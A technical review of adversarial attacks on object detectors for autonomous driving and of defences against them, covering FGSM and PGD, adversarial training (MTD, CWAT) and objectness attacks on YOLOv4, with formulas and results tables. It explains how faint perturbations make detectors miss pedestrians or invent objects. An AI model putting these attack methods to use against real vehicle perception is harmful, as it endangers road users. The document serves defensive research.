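# Making object detectors for autonomous driving robust to adversarial attack: feature correction and adversarial training

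## What a driving detector does and how an attack changes its output

An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and names its class. An autonomous vehicle runs a detector continuously to find the vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles around it. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the sensors that supply the data, mainly cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Where the driving software consists of separate modules, the planner works from the detector's list of boxes rather than from the image, so it does not account for a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

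An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. The change can be too faint for a person to notice and still make a detector miss a pedestrian, misplace a car or report an object on an empty road. Researchers have mostly tried to make detectors robust by training them on attacked images, correcting the distortions an attack causes inside the network, or building detectors that change their computation when the input looks attacked.

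### From pixels to boxes

A camera detector starts with a backbone, a large neural network that turns the image into features. Features are the arrays of numbers that a network computes between its input and output. Developers usually train the backbone on image classification first, then adapt it to detection. Smaller networks, called heads, use the features at each location to produce class scores, box coordinates and, in many designs, an objectness score, which estimates whether the location contains any object.

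Neighbouring locations respond to the same car, so the heads produce many overlapping boxes for it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

A two-stage detector proposes regions, then classifies them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is the standard example. Its first stage slides a small network over the backbone's features and considers nine reference boxes, or anchors, at each position (three sizes in three shapes). For each anchor, it outputs an objectness score and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) leaves roughly 2,000 proposals, and the second stage classifies up to 300 of the best and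 adjusts their boxes.

One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, so the network outputs 98 boxes in a single pass. YOLO ran at 45 frames per second, against 5 for Faster R-CNN with its larger backbone, though on different graphics cards.

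Both designs are over ten years old, and later versions of each are still in use. *SimPB++* (2026), which presents a multi-camera detector, divides current methods into transformers and convolutional networks of these two kinds. Transformer detectors began with DETR, which predicts the whole set of objects directly and needs no NMS. This matters for security because some attacks work by overwhelming NMS.

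### IoU and mAP

To decide whether a predicted box counts as correct, evaluators compute intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Suppose a car fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the right size 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and the union is 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. This is a correct detection at the common threshold of 0.5, but an error on KITTI, a road-scene benchmark. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* sets KITTI's required overlap at 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. For a pedestrian whose box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the same 20-pixel error gives an IoU of only 0.33, which fails even at 0.5.

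Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard measure of a detector's accuracy. Evaluators sort all detections of one class by confidence and go down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes.

Suppose a test set contains three cars, and the detector outputs three car boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first and third boxes are correct, the second is wrong, and the detector never finds the third car. Precision is 1 when it finds its first car and 2/3 when it finds its second. Each car is worth a third of the recall, so AP = (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 0.56. If AP for pedestrians is 0.80, mAP over the two classes is 0.68. Now suppose an attack pushes the score of the best car box below the detector's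 reporting threshold. The wrong box is then ranked first, precision is 1/2 at the one remaining correct box, and AP for cars falls to 0.17. With pedestrian AP unchanged, mAP falls to 0.48, but a reader can't tell from that figure which car disappeared or how close it was.

On unattacked photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, Faster R-CNN reached an mAP of 73.2% and YOLO reached 63.4%. Papers define mAP differently, so their figures are not always comparable. For example, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "mAP" only for a score that is also averaged over several IoU thresholds, which is a harsher measure than mAP at a threshold of 0.5 alone.

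### How an attack can succeed

A detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier, where an attack either changes the label or fails. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) see this as one reason why research on robust detectors lags behind research on robust classifiers.

The attacker can make an object vanish from the detector's output by lowering its objectness or pushing its class towards "background". Dense Adversary Generation, an early attack, targets all the correct proposals in an image at once. It repeatedly raises the score of a wrong class and lowers that of the right one until no correct proposal is left. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), a review, reports that the attack failed to finish within 150 steps on under 1% of images. The same method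 can leave the box in place and change only the label, so that a stop sign is labelled as some other object. The attacker can also make the detector report a car in the wrong place or at the wrong size. If the box's IoU falls below the threshold, an evaluator counts both a miss and a false alarm.

Other attacks add objects. Daedalus makes the detector produce a dense crowd of confident boxes and shrinks them until they barely overlap, so that NMS does not delete them. According to the same review, it reduced mAP to zero and raised the false positive rate to 99%. Producing many boxes also slows NMS, which has to compare them with one another. Phantom Sponges exploits this to slow the whole system with a single perturbation that works on many images. A correct list of objects that arrives too late may be no more useful to the vehicle than a wrong one. Detectors of the DETR type have no NMS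 step for these two attacks to exploit, but this does not show that they resist attacks that make objects vanish.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim. It can differ greatly from the drop in mAP. An attack that makes the detector miss one chosen pedestrian every time has a success rate of 100% but may barely lower mAP on a large test set.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

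Most of the literature studies digital attacks, which alter the image file directly. The attacker can usually change every pixel by a small amount. The largest change allowed to any pixel is called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon) and usually measured on a scale of 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, a pixel of brightness 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. To make these changes, the attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the detector.

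An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that covers part of the scene and can change the pixels there by any amount. It can be visible, and the attacker needs access only to the street, but the patch must keep working as light, distance and viewing angle change. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* leaves patches out because they follow a different threat model. The separation is reasonable, but a detector's ability to withstand faint changes to the whole image does not show that it can withstand patches.

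An attack depends as much on what the attacker knows about the model as on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights and must either send images to the model and observe its outputs or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Transfer is unreliable. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors. This is encouraging for the security of those detectors against attackers without their weights, but it does not show how well they would withstand a white-box attack.

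In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. If the defence cleans the image before detection, for example, the attacker includes the cleaning step when computing the perturbation. Tests without adaptive attacks tend to overestimate robustness, since they only show that the defence stops attacks designed for an undefended model.

### FGSM and PGD

Training adjusts the weights of a network to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

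$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how quickly the loss rises or falls as each pixel's value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

A made-up score with three inputs shows the step in full. Let the detector report an object when

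$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$$

is above zero, and let the input be $x = (0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.6)$. Then $s = 1.0 - 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4$, and the detector reports the object, correctly. Take the logistic loss $L = \log(1 + e^{-s})$, which shrinks as the score of a real object rises. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is a negative multiple of the weights, here about $(-0.80,\ 1.20,\ -0.40)$, with signs $(-1, +1, -1)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attacked input is $x' = (0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$, and the new score is $0.8 - 1.5 + 0.5 = -0.2$. The object is gone. No input moved by more than 0.1, yet the score fell by 0.6, because all three changes pushed it the same way.

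The drop equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so it grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues write it as $\epsilon m n$, for $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million inputs. If their weights average only 0.001 in size, changing every input by 1/255 of the brightness range can move a linear score by about 7. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. FGSM is exactly the worst allowed attack on a linear model. On one that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range.

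*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, and that an image and its attacked version do not lie in the same linear region. This is evidence against the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. FGSM often works anyway, but if the gradient changes along the way, a single long step will not generally find the worst perturbation, so it makes sense to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

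That is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for testing and training:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget. At step $t$, the attacker moves the image by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

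For a detector, $L$ usually has separate terms for class, box position and objectness. The attacker can raise their sum without choosing which error results, or use one term to cause a particular failure.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs that are generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

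It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct answer, which for a detector means the true boxes and their classes.
- $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains every perturbation within the budget.
- $\max$ picks the perturbation that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. This is the attacker's problem.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ takes the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution that the images come from. In practice this is the training set.
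- $\min_\theta$ picks the weights $\theta$ for which that average worst-case loss is smallest. This is the defender's problem.

Adversarial training uses the network's current weights to attack each batch of images, usually by PGD, and then updates the weights on the attacked batch as if it were ordinary data. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the method takes a lot of computation.

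Adversarial training gives partial protection. Mądry and colleagues' best classifier for handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 46% against white-box attacks and above 64% against black-box transfer attacks. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than those that only classify clean images.

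If the loss were small for every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack could succeed. However, PGD finds a high loss but is not guaranteed to find the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, found that the final losses were close together, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence for small classifiers, but detectors are harder, partly because the terms of their loss can pull training in different directions.

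### Feature deviation

The formulas so far treat the network as a single function from pixels to loss. Some defences intervene in between. Write $f_l(x)$ for the features that layer $l$ computes from image $x$. The feature deviation at that layer is the difference between the features of the attacked image and those of the same image unattacked:

$$\Delta_l = f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x)$$

In the three-input example, one weighted sum turned changes of 0.1 into a change of 0.6. In a deep network, the next layer would receive that larger change. If each of ten layers enlarged the change by half, it would end up about 58 times its original size. Real layers do not all amplify changes, but an attacker who follows the gradient through the whole network is searching for input changes that they do amplify.

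This report uses "deviation calibration", which is not an established term, to mean any step, in training or in use, that measures or reduces feature deviation. Measuring the deviation is easy in the laboratory, where both the clean and attacked images are available. A vehicle on the road has only the image from its camera, so a defence must either estimate the deviation or be trained beforehand to keep it small.

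### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets, only two of which consist of road scenes. PASCAL VOC 2007 has about 5,000 images each for training and testing. Its 20 classes include cars, buses, bicycles and people, but also sofas, sheep and bottles. COCO is much larger. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) describes it as a collection of everyday scenes with common objects in their natural surroundings, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) counts more than 1.5 million labelled objects in 80 categories.

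KITTI and nuScenes are driving datasets. KITTI's detection benchmark has 7,481 training and 7,518 test images (cvlibs, *Object Detection Evaluation*). nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR, with three-dimensional boxes labelling 23 classes (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019). Its scores are not interchangeable with those of other benchmarks because it matches a prediction to an object by the distance between their centres, not by IoU (*Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

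Much of the work on robust detectors uses VOC and COCO. These experiments can show whether a defence works at all, and there is no obvious reason why its mechanism would fail on road scenes. However, the scores may not carry over to driving data. KITTI's moderate level includes partly hidden objects only 25 pixels high, and for a box that small, an error of a few pixels can determine whether the detection counts as correct.

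## Adversarial training from several task losses

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues defined it, gives the attacker one loss to raise, which suits a classifier. A detector has at least two, a classification loss for the class of each box and a localisation loss for its position and size. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) extended adversarial training to detectors by attacking each loss separately and training on whichever attack did more damage. Later papers call this method MTD, for "multi-task domain". *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) proposed CWAT, which stops the most common kind of object in an image from dominating the attack.

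Both methods are now outdated. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) repeated the tests with attacks that took smaller steps. The robustness figures changed, and neither method clearly outperformed plain adversarial training on the total loss.

### Two losses that share a backbone

Zhang and Wang worked with one-stage detectors, in which the classification and localisation heads read the same backbone features. The detector trains on the sum of the two losses:

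$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{loc}}$$

Many earlier attacks raised only one of these loss terms and still ruined the detector's output. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the shared backbone, where a weakness affects every head that depends on it, and to NMS, which uses class scores and box positions together, so corrupting either one changes which boxes it keeps.

They checked this on a detector trained only on clean images. They attacked each image in one step with a budget of 8 and looked at the candidate boxes near real objects, before NMS. Attacking either the classification loss or the localisation loss lowered both the share of correct classes and the average IoU of the boxes.

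The two attacks still change the image in different ways. Zhang and Wang plotted the gradients of the two losses against each other for each pixel and found that the values covered different ranges and often differed in direction. They then attacked a single image many times from random starting points, using one loss or the other, and mapped the results with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together. The two groups of attacked images overlapped, but each also covered a large region that the other did not. A t-SNE map of one image is weak evidence about images in general, but the difference isn't surprising, since a change that makes a car look like a bus need not move its edges.

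Two made-up gradients show what happens when the attacker adds the losses together. Suppose an image has three pixels, and the gradients are

$$g_{\text{cls}} = (5,\,-3,\,1), \qquad g_{\text{loc}} = (4,\,1,\,-2)$$

Both losses rise if the first pixel gets brighter. They disagree about the other two. FGSM looks only at signs, so let each pixel move by 1 and treat the losses as linear:

| Loss under attack | Change to the pixels | Rise in classification loss | Rise in localisation loss | Rise in total |
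|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | (+1, −1, +1) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Localisation | (+1, +1, −1) | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | (+1, −1, −1) | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Attacking the total loss raises neither the classification loss nor the localisation loss as far as it could. The classification loss has the larger gradient at the second pixel and so determines the direction in which that pixel changes, while the localisation loss determines the direction for the third.

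However, the compromise also raises the total loss the most, as it always will for a small enough step, because the signs of the summed gradient are the best choice for the summed loss. A higher total loss after a single small step therefore can't be the reason to attack the losses separately. Zhang and Wang argue instead that the conflicting gradients interfere with each other, and that a detector learns more from an image that attacks one task without interference. Whether the detector does learn more has to be tested by experiment.

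### How MTD makes its training images

In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker may choose any perturbation within the budget. MTD narrows the choice:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\bar{x}\,\in\,\mathcal{S}_{\text{cls}}\,\cup\,\mathcal{S}_{\text{loc}}} L(\theta, \bar{x}, y)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}_{\text{cls}}$ contains the images within the budget that maximise the classification loss, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{loc}}$ contains those that maximise the localisation loss, and $y$ stands for the true boxes and classes. The attacker must pick from one set or the other, but the total loss decides which. Finding the exact maximum would be far too slow, so the algorithm approximates it with a single FGSM step for each loss. For every image in a batch, it does the following:

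1. Move the image to a random point within the budget.
2. From that point, take one full-budget FGSM step that raises the classification loss. Move any pixel that has left the budget or the valid brightness range back to the limit.
3. From the same starting point, do the same with the localisation loss.
4. Compute the total loss on both attacked images and keep the image with the higher loss.
5. Update the detector's weights to reduce the total loss on the images kept.

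With the made-up gradients above, MTD would keep the classification attack, because 10 is more than 8. It chooses once per image, so two cars in the same image get the same attack even if attacking the classes would do more harm to one and attacking the boxes more harm to the other. MTD uses the clean image only as the starting point and never trains the detector on it. Its formulation has no separate term for objectness.

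### What MTD achieved

The main experiments used SSD (single-shot multi-box detector), a one-stage detector whose backbone was VGG16, an older classification network. Zhang and Wang trained it from scratch on about 16,000 PASCAL VOC images, resized to 300 by 300 pixels, and tested it on the VOC 2007 test set. The budget was 8 in both training and testing, which they considered large enough to be a serious test while leaving the image close to the original. A budget of only 2 cut a standard detector's mAP from about 72% to about 4%.

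They compared MTD with adversarial training on one loss alone and on the total loss. They also tried two published attacks that they had not used in training, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) and RAP, which combines a loss on labels with a loss on the shapes of boxes. The figures are mAP in percent, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Images used in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
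|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Attacks on total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Attacks on classification loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Attacks on localisation loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

On these figures, training on attacks against the total loss was a poor choice. MTD beat it in every column, by 9.3 points on clean images and 10.8 under the classification attack. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also found that attacking the total loss worked about as well as, or worse than, attacking the classification loss alone. Its training scheme therefore also makes two attacked images from each input, one for each task loss.

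The two rows for single losses are odd because each detector did better than the other against the kind of attack it had not trained on. The difference was slight for classification attacks and clear for localisation attacks. Zhang and Wang conclude that nobody can know in advance which loss to train on, which is a reason to use both. The result may also mean that the figures depend heavily on details of the training and the attack. In the tests that Chen and colleagues published, the detector trained on localisation attacks scored only 14.6% against a ten-step classification attack, compared with 23.6% for the detector trained on classification attacks.

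Zhang and Wang also applied MTD to SSD with two other backbones and to three other one-stage detectors, including YOLOv3. Under the DAG attack, the standard versions all scored 0.5% or less, while the MTD versions scored between 22.9% and 29.4%.

COCO was harder. Adversarial training lowered the score of SSD with VGG16 from 39.8% to 27.8% on clean images and raised it from 2.8% to 16.5% under a 20-step RAP attack. Some other detectors seemed to lose very little when attacked, but a small drop is less impressive when the clean score is already low. SSD with a DarkNet53 backbone, for example, scored 20.9% on clean images and 18.8% under attack.

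Zhang and Wang also tested the MTD detector on adversarial images made to fool other detectors, and it scored between 49.2% and 49.5%. They take this as evidence that the detector is robust to transferred attacks. However, it scored 48.0% on clean images, so the attacks did no measurable harm. Without a matching test on an undefended SSD, it is hard to tell how much of that result was due to the defence and how much to attacks that transferred badly.

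MTD detectors had particular trouble with small objects and with classes that look alike. These failures would matter on a road, where a distant pedestrian appears small.

### Why common classes dominate an attack

MTD separates the losses by task but combines those of all the objects in an image. SSD matches each real object to the anchors that overlap it with an IoU above 0.5, then averages the losses over all matched anchors. This gives every matched anchor the same weight, so a class with many anchors in the image strongly influences the direction in which each pixel changes.

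Suppose a street scene contains a row of parked cars with 40 matched anchors and one pedestrian with 2. Brightening a certain pixel by one unit would raise the loss by 0.1 at each car anchor and lower it by 1 at each pedestrian anchor. The average effect is

$$\frac{40 \times 0.1 - 2 \times 1}{42} \approx +0.05$$

so the attacker brightens the pixel. This slightly hurts the detection of the cars and makes the pedestrian easier to find. If many pixels behave in this way, the detector trains on images in which the cars are under heavy attack and the pedestrian is hardly under attack at all.

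CWAT averages within each class first, and then over the classes:

$$L_{\text{class}} = \frac{A_1 + \dots + A_C}{C}, \qquad A_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{O \in c}\Big(\hat{l}_{\text{cls}}(O) + \hat{l}_{\text{loc}}(O)\Big)$$

$C$ is the number of classes in the image, $A_c$ is the average loss for class $c$, $n_c$ is the number of matched anchors for that class, and $O$ ranges over those anchors. In the street scene, cars and pedestrians now count equally. The effect of brightening the pixel becomes $(0.1 - 1)/2 = -0.45$, so the attacker darkens it instead.

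The hats on the losses mark a second change, in which Chen and colleagues cap each object's classification loss and localisation loss at 6. Without the cap, a single object can also dominate, because once the detector is wrong about it, the attacker can keep raising its loss without limit by making the detector more confidently wrong. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, the classification cap is reached when the probability of the true class falls to $e^{-6}$, or about 0.25%. Beyond that point the gradient of the capped loss is zero, so the attack concentrates on objects that the detector still gets right.

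CWAT uses the weighted, capped loss only to make the attacked image. It then trains the detector on that image with the ordinary total loss.

Chen and colleagues object to Zhang and Wang's use of separate attacks on the two task losses, because an attack on one loss may leave the other head largely unharmed. CWAT therefore attacks both losses at once and caps them so that neither dominates. Chen and colleagues' experiments give mixed support for the combined attack. A detector trained on the sum of the two losses without a cap scored 17.3% on VOC under a ten-step classification attack. Capping each task's loss at 6 raised this to 21.8%, still below the 22.1% of their version of MTD, which kept the attacks separate. With a cap of 2 on the classification loss and 6 on the localisation loss, the detector reached 22.6%, but it scored 30.2% under the localisation attack, compared with 35.1% for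 MTD. Only the versions with caps on each object beat MTD under both attacks.

### What class weighting added

Chen and colleagues used SSD with VGG16 and a budget of 8, like Zhang and Wang. They had no official code for MTD, so they wrote their own version and gave it the same fast training procedure as CWAT. They also tested an "object-wise" method, which has the cap on each object but not the weighting by class. This is the most useful comparison, since it isolates what the weighting adds. The figures are again mAP in percent, and both attacks are ten-step PGD:

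| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, classification attack | VOC, localisation attack | COCO, clean | COCO, classification attack | COCO, localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| MTD (fast version) | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Object-wise | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

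On VOC, CWAT beat MTD by 4.7 points in clean accuracy but by only 0.3 and 1.6 points under attack. The class weighting gave no visible benefit, as the object-wise method scored slightly higher on every measure. Chen and colleagues explain that most VOC images contain few objects and few classes, so the weighting has little to balance.

On COCO, where images are more crowded, CWAT did beat the object-wise method, by 4.2 points under the classification attack. Its lead over MTD was smaller, at 1.2 and 2.1 points, and it lost half a point on clean images. This pattern fits the explanation. A road scene with many cars and a few pedestrians is closer to COCO images, so the weighting might help there too, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on driving data.

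These gains are small compared with the uncertainty about the baseline. Zhang and Wang reported 29.1% for MTD under a classification attack on VOC, while Chen and colleagues got 22.1% from their own version. This 7-point gap, which may be partly due to a different number of attack steps, is much larger than any of CWAT's gains under attack. The DAG results differ even more, so two results are clearly not comparable just because the attacks share a name. The standard SSD scored 0.3% under DAG in the 2019 paper and 29.1% in the 2021 paper, which had adapted the attack to one-stage detectors.

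Chen and colleagues also turned the class-weighted loss into an attack. It was somewhat stronger than the others they tried, reducing the CWAT detector to 19.9% on VOC, compared with 22.0% under an attack built on MTD. Their results for each class under this attack do not support the claim that CWAT improves robustness evenly. The CWAT detector scored 43.5% on cars, 33.8% on bicycles and 31.6% on people, but only 8.7% on cats and 3.3% on cows. The object-wise detector did better on cats and cows, with 10.0% and 5.8%. Under the MTD attack, CWAT did better on cows, with 8.9% compared with 5.4% for the object-wise detector. The two detectors scored within a point of each other on people under either attack.

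### The cost in time and clean accuracy

Ordinary training needs one backward pass for each update. MTD as Zhang and Wang published it needs three, one for each of its two attacks and one for the update, plus forward passes to compare the attacked images. Chen and colleagues put the figure at 23 because they assumed ten-step attacks (ten passes for each loss, two for the comparison and one for the update). CWAT needs two. It uses "free" adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times in a row (four in this case) and carries the perturbation over from one use to the next, so the attack builds up over several updates.

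CWAT trained 3.19 times faster than a ten-step version of MTD on four graphics cards. The published MTD algorithm takes only one step per loss, so CWAT's advantage over it would presumably be much smaller. The speedup does not come from class weighting, since Chen and colleagues also sped up MTD with the technique that makes CWAT faster.

The loss of clean accuracy is the more serious problem. On VOC, MTD lowered SSD's accuracy from 72.1% to 48.0%, and CWAT lowered that of a slightly better SSD from 75.2% to 51.3%. On COCO, CWAT's score was little more than half that of the standard detector. Nearly all the images a vehicle processes are unattacked, so a detector that lost this much accuracy would be hard to justify on the road, even if the robustness figures had held up.

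Zhang and Wang treat the drop in clean accuracy as the detector's version of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness already found in classifiers, and they leave managing it to later work. Chen and colleagues do not explain the drop. Its size depends on how the losses are used in training. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, clean accuracy ranged from 38.7% to 51.9% depending only on which loss the training attacks targeted, and Chen and colleagues changed it by a similar amount by capping the losses differently. Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, later attributed the drop to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones.

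## Adversarial training on the objectness score in road scenes

MTD and CWAT attack class scores and box positions, but neither targets objectness separately. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Choi and Tian (2022) built an attack and a training method around the objectness loss and tested them on road scenes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used the same loss in *Can't Slow Me Down* to defend against attacks that slow the detector down.

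### Why objectness is an effective target

Many YOLO detectors score a box by multiplying its objectness by its class probability, then discard boxes that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, a pedestrian's box with an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.95 is kept, with a score of 0.86. If an attack lowers the objectness to 0.2, the score falls to 0.19 and the detector misses the pedestrian, although the class probability hasn't changed. An attack can also make the detector report a car on an empty road. A box there with an objectness of 0.02 and a probability of 0.6 for "car" scores only 0.01, but raising the objectness to 0.8 increases the score to 0.48, which is above the threshold.

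A high class probability on an empty road is not far-fetched. Choi and Tian used YOLOv4, which trains on the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The classification loss counts only boxes that contain a real object, so it does nothing to keep class probabilities low on the background. Only the objectness loss penalises false detections there. If $C_k$ is the predicted objectness of box $k$, and the correct value is 1 for an object and 0 for background, then

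$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{objects}} \log C_k \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{background}} \log(1 - C_k)$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the background boxes. An attacker can raise this loss by lowering $C_k$ on real objects or by raising it on the background. Most boxes are background, so there are far more places to invent an object than to hide one. The attacked images that Choi and Tian show do contain many false objects.

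Objectness attacks existed before 2022. *TOG* (2020) used the gradient of the objectness loss to make objects vanish, appear or change class. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) explains that the vanishing attack uses this loss because it dominates the decision on whether an object exists.

### What "45.17% more effective" means

Choi and Tian tested on KITTI, using the car, cyclist and pedestrian classes, and on COCO_traffic, which keeps eight road-related classes of COCO. KITTI's test images have no public labels, so they split the training images in half and tested on the second half. The undefended detector's mAP was 80.10% on KITTI and 66.10% on COCO_traffic, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

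They then attacked each loss separately, and the total loss, with FGSM and ten-step PGD. These are the falls in mAP, in percentage points, at a budget of 8:

| Loss under attack | KITTI, FGSM | KITTI, PGD | COCO_traffic, FGSM | COCO_traffic, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 10.44 | 10.66 | 3.30 | 3.24 |
| Classification | 9.65 | 9.59 | 3.22 | 3.58 |
| Total | 22.04 | 55.48 | 12.33 | 46.88 |
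| Objectness | 27.31 | 55.83 | 12.45 | 47.08 |

According to the abstract, objectness attacks are 45.17% more effective than attacks on the other losses on KITTI and 43.50% more effective on COCO_traffic. Both figures are differences in mAP points. Under PGD, the objectness attack lowered mAP by 55.83 points on KITTI and 47.08 on COCO_traffic, while the stronger of the two attacks on a single other loss lowered it by 10.66 and 3.58. The objectness attack therefore reduced mAP by about five times as much on KITTI and thirteen times as much on COCO_traffic.

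The objectness attack had a much smaller advantage over an attack on YOLOv4's total training loss, at 0.35 and 0.20 points under PGD. The gap is small because the total loss already includes objectness. A very small perturbation also did most of the damage. At a budget of 2, the detector had already lost 42.64 points on KITTI under the objectness attack.

### Training with one-step attacks

Choi and Tian's training algorithm extends MTD. It adds a third attacked copy of each image, made to increase the objectness loss, and trains on the clean image together with whichever attacked copy has the highest total loss.

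Ten-step PGD on three losses would need 30 gradient computations per image before each update. Choi and Tian take a single FGSM step for each loss, which needs three. FGSM from the clean image moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, and a detector can learn to handle those perturbations while staying vulnerable to others. A random start makes the training perturbations more varied. With a budget of 4, a pixel that starts at +2 and takes a step of −4 ends at −2. If the step is +4, it reaches +6 and the projection moves it back to +4. Choi and Tian took the combination of a random start and a single step from work on classifiers. They describe it as being as effective as PGD training, but they did not train YOLOv4 with PGD to check.

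They trained with a budget of 4 and tested against ten-step PGD at the same budget. The figures are mAP in percent:

| Images used in training | KITTI, objectness attack | KITTI, total-loss attack | COCO_traffic, objectness attack | COCO_traffic, total-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 28.43 | 28.63 | 22.17 | 22.29 |
| Attacks on total loss | 39.65 | 40.65 | 34.58 | 33.44 |
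| MTD | 36.13 | 35.94 | 33.26 | 33.20 |
| Attacks on localisation loss | 37.86 | 37.61 | 33.23 | 32.10 |
| Attacks on classification loss | 39.29 | 39.70 | 31.71 | 31.58 |
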